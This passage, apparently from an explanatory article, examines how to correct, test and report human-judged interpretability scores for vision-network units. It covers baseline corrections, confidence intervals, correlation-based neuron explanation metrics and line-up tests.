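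If a study counts a unit as interpretable when most judges approve it, the correction should use the share of random sets that pass the same vote as its false-positive rate. Calculating this rate from individual judges' answers, assuming they err independently, could make it far too low.

### Three corrections for two-option tasks

In a two-option task, judges can score above 50% by using clues unrelated to what a unit responds to. Let *a* be their accuracy in the ordinary task and *b* their accuracy in a control that removes the useful information. Researchers can correct the score in at least three ways:

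- Subtraction gives *a* − *b*.
- Rescaling divides the gain by the room left above the baseline, (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).
- The difference of z-scores is *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), where *z* converts each proportion into a point on the standard normal distribution.

Colin and colleagues measured baselines of 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The table applies each correction to the 83% and 80% from the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The margins in the last column assume that every answer is independent:

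| Correction | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 minus ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 80% | −3.0 ± 2.1 points |
| Subtraction | 23.0 points | 26.4 points | +3.4 ± 3.7 points |
| Rescaling | 57.5% | 56.9% | −0.6 ± 5.8 points |
| Difference of z-scores | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 ± 0.11 |

Subtracting the baseline is valid only if the clues add the same number of percentage points however well the judge understands the unit. They can't do this near the top of the scale, because a judge who starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one who starts at 53.6% can gain up to 46.4. Subtraction therefore favours the network with the lower baseline, especially when scores are high.

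Rescaling assumes that the judge recognises the theme and answers correctly in a share *k* of trials, and in the rest uses the clues and succeeds at the baseline rate *b*. Overall accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, and solving for *k* gives the rescaled score. The assumption is plausible if people look for the theme first and start ruling out images only when they can't find it. It fails if the clues tend to work in the same trials in which the theme is clear, because the judge then succeeds at less than the baseline rate on units with no visible theme.

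The z-score correction assumes that judges have a graded impression of each image, that the theme and the clues both strengthen it, and that these two effects add up without changing the random variation in the impression. If the theme and the clues each bring their own independent variation, and the judge combines them as well as possible, the squares of the z-scores add up instead under signal detection theory. The corrected scores are then √(*z*(*a*)² − *z*(*b*)²), or 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.84 for ViT-B/32, so this small change in the theory puts ResNet-50 ahead again.

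The published results don't show which of these models describes the judges best. Researchers could find out by varying how clear the theme is and how useful the clues are, then checking which formula predicts the combined scores. Until then, they should choose a correction before they see the data and report whether the other corrections give the same ranking.

### Did the ranking really reverse?

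Colin and colleagues did not test whether sampling error could explain their 3.4-point gap, which is calculated from four scores. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each of 84 units per network, so the 83% and 80% scores each come from about 2,520 answers. The two baselines come from 2,480 and 1,840 answers. If the answers are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* for the four scores. This gives a 95% interval of 3.4 ± 3.7 points, or −0.3 to 7.1, which includes zero.

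The real interval is probably wider. Some units are much easier than others, so 30 answers about one unit contain less information than 30 answers about different units. If answers about the same unit have a correlation of 0.1, and assuming that the control trials also covered 84 units, the margin grows to about ±7 points. The 83% and 80% are also rounded to whole numbers, which alone could have changed the gap by up to a point.

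The two studies may also have screened their participants differently. Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses across all their experiments and rejected 57,310 of them, mostly because people failed quality checks. Careful participants will probably do better at both the ordinary task and the control. If the control had looser checks, its baselines would be too low to compare with the 2023 participants' scores.

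So there is no good evidence that either network is easier to interpret than the other. The 6.4-point difference between their baselines is better supported, with a margin of ±3.0 if the answers are independent and about ±5.5 with the same correlation within units. That is enough to support Colin and colleagues' main criticism, that researchers shouldn't compare raw scores from this task as if every network had a baseline of 50%.

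When a study compares more networks, some differences will look significant by chance. Nine networks make 36 pairs. Zimmermann and colleagues used Holm's method, which sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. Researchers should also use Holm's method when they compare corrected scores, with intervals that include the uncertainty in every baseline.

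### Testing beyond the top images

Even a perfect correction for false themes applies only to the images that judges saw. When those images are a unit's top images, a phrase can describe all of them and still describe the unit poorly.

In a common test, people say whether a phrase fits the images that most strongly activate a neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this test measures only *recall*, the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept the phrase describes, and not *precision*, the share of images containing the concept that activate the neuron.

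Suppose a neuron is active for 500 of 50,000 photographs. All 500 show animals, and 450 of them show terriers. If 20,000 of the 50,000 photographs show animals, the label "animal" has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 2.5%. If 600 show terriers, the label "terrier" has a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%. A test on the top images would still score "animal" higher, because it doesn't measure precision.

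Oikarinen and colleagues instead measure the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept across all the images. If *a*ᵢ is the activation for image *i* and *c*ᵢ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is not, the correlation is

*ρ* = (1/*N*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *μ*ₐ)(*c*ᵢ − *μ*_c) / (*σ*ₐ*σ*_c),

where *μ* and *σ* are means and standard deviations. If we treat the neuron as simply on or off, the correlation is 0.12 for "animal" and 0.82 for "terrier". An unrelated label should score close to zero, so this measure has a more predictable baseline than a question about themes. A random direction could still correlate with some label, however, so a claim that particular neurons are special would need that comparison as well.

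Having people label every image is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. Its sampling method uses SigLIP, a model that links images and text, to estimate which images contain the concept. It selects 20% of the sample evenly from the whole collection, and for the rest it favours images that are likely to affect the correlation. To avoid bias, it gives a tenth of the weight to an image that is ten times as likely to be selected as under even sampling. The method reduces the number of images people need to label by a factor of about 13.

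Rater errors are a particular problem for rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of 50,000 images and raters are wrong 23% of the time. A rater who labelled every image would correctly mark 385 as containing the concept and wrongly mark 11,385. If three raters made independent errors and the majority decided, they would still wrongly mark about 6,650 images.

*Beyond Top Activations* deals with this by estimating the probability that the concept is present. If *β* is the probability before anyone has looked and *η* is the error rate, the odds after the ratings are

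[*β*/(1 − *β*)] × [(1 − *η*)/*η*]^(yes votes − no votes).

With *β* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.23, three "yes" votes out of three give a probability of 66%, and two out of three give only 15%. A majority vote would count both as certain. The researchers also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability, and found that their method needed about a third as many ratings per image. The method still assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so it will be too confident when an image misleads most of them in the same way.

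Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study compared five ways of generating explanations for 100 neurons in each of two networks. Three people rated each of 180 images per neuron. The highest average correlations were about 0.2, so even the best method left most of the variation in the neurons' activations unexplained.

The leading method was Linear Explanations, which is designed to explain the whole range of a neuron's activations. Newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrated on the top images and produced labels that were too specific. The comparison could have favoured Linear Explanations because, as tested, it used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also supplied the starting probabilities for the ratings. In the 2025 version, its lead over the next-best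 method for the vision transformer was 0.05 with SigLIP's probabilities and 0.03 when every image had the same starting probability.

### Hiding the real set in a line-up

Statisticians face a similar problem when they look at graphs, because people see trends and clusters in random data. In 2009, Andreas Buja and colleagues proposed a test based on a police line-up. The researcher hides the graph of the real data among graphs of data generated without a real pattern, then asks someone who hasn't seen the real graph which one stands out. Hadley Wickham and colleagues developed the idea further in 2010. The 2009 proposal also includes a practice round, called the Rorschach protocol after the inkblot test, in which people see only graphs of random data and learn how much apparent structure chance can produce.

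The same test works for units. A researcher puts a unit's images on a page with nine matched random sets, all with the same layout, and asks which set has the clearest theme. If the real set is no different from the others, each judge has a 10% chance of choosing it. The probability that at least three of five independent judges do so is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.009.

The judges compare the sets directly, so they don't have to decide how much resemblance counts as a theme. The result therefore doesn't depend on how generous or strict each judge is, and the researcher doesn't need a separate hit rate to test whether the unit stands out.

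The figure of 0.009 is valid only if the judges choose independently, which they may not do when they all see the same page. In the extreme case, one set looks so striking that all five judges pick it, and if the unit has no theme, that set will be the unit's own 10% of the time. Giving each judge different random sets reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the unit's images may be alike by chance. Each judge should therefore also see a different sample of the unit's strongly activating images.

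A real set can also stand out for an uninteresting reason, such as having brighter images than the others or two near-copies of the same photograph. Asking judges to name the theme and testing that name on new images would expose many of these cases. As with any matched comparison, random sets that are too similar to the unit's images can hide a clear theme, so the real set may have a theme even if judges fail to pick it.

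Line-ups are best for testing claims about a few units. Across 1,000 units without a theme, about nine would pass the three-out-of-five rule by chance. To compare methods, a researcher could instead give each unit's line-up to one judge and rescale the share of correct picks. If judges pick the real set for 55% of a method's units, the corrected score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 50%. Each method needs its own matched random sets, and these should be equally difficult across methods. Otherwise, the method whose random sets look less coherent will have an unfair advantage.

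### What a study should report

- The uncorrected score for each method, with the number of units, judges and judgements.
- How the researchers made the random sets, how many there were, and the score for each one.
- Whether the false-positive rate counts sets or items, and whether it comes from individual answers or a majority vote.
- Where the hit rate came from, and the corrected shares for a plausible range of hit rates.
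- The correction the researchers chose in advance, and whether other reasonable corrections change the order of the methods.
- A 95% interval for the difference between methods that includes the uncertainty in the baselines and keeps judgements of the same set together.
- The quality checks for participants, which should be the same in the main task and the control.
- Whether judges saw only the top images or a wider range, and how well the themes they named predicted a unit's response to new images.
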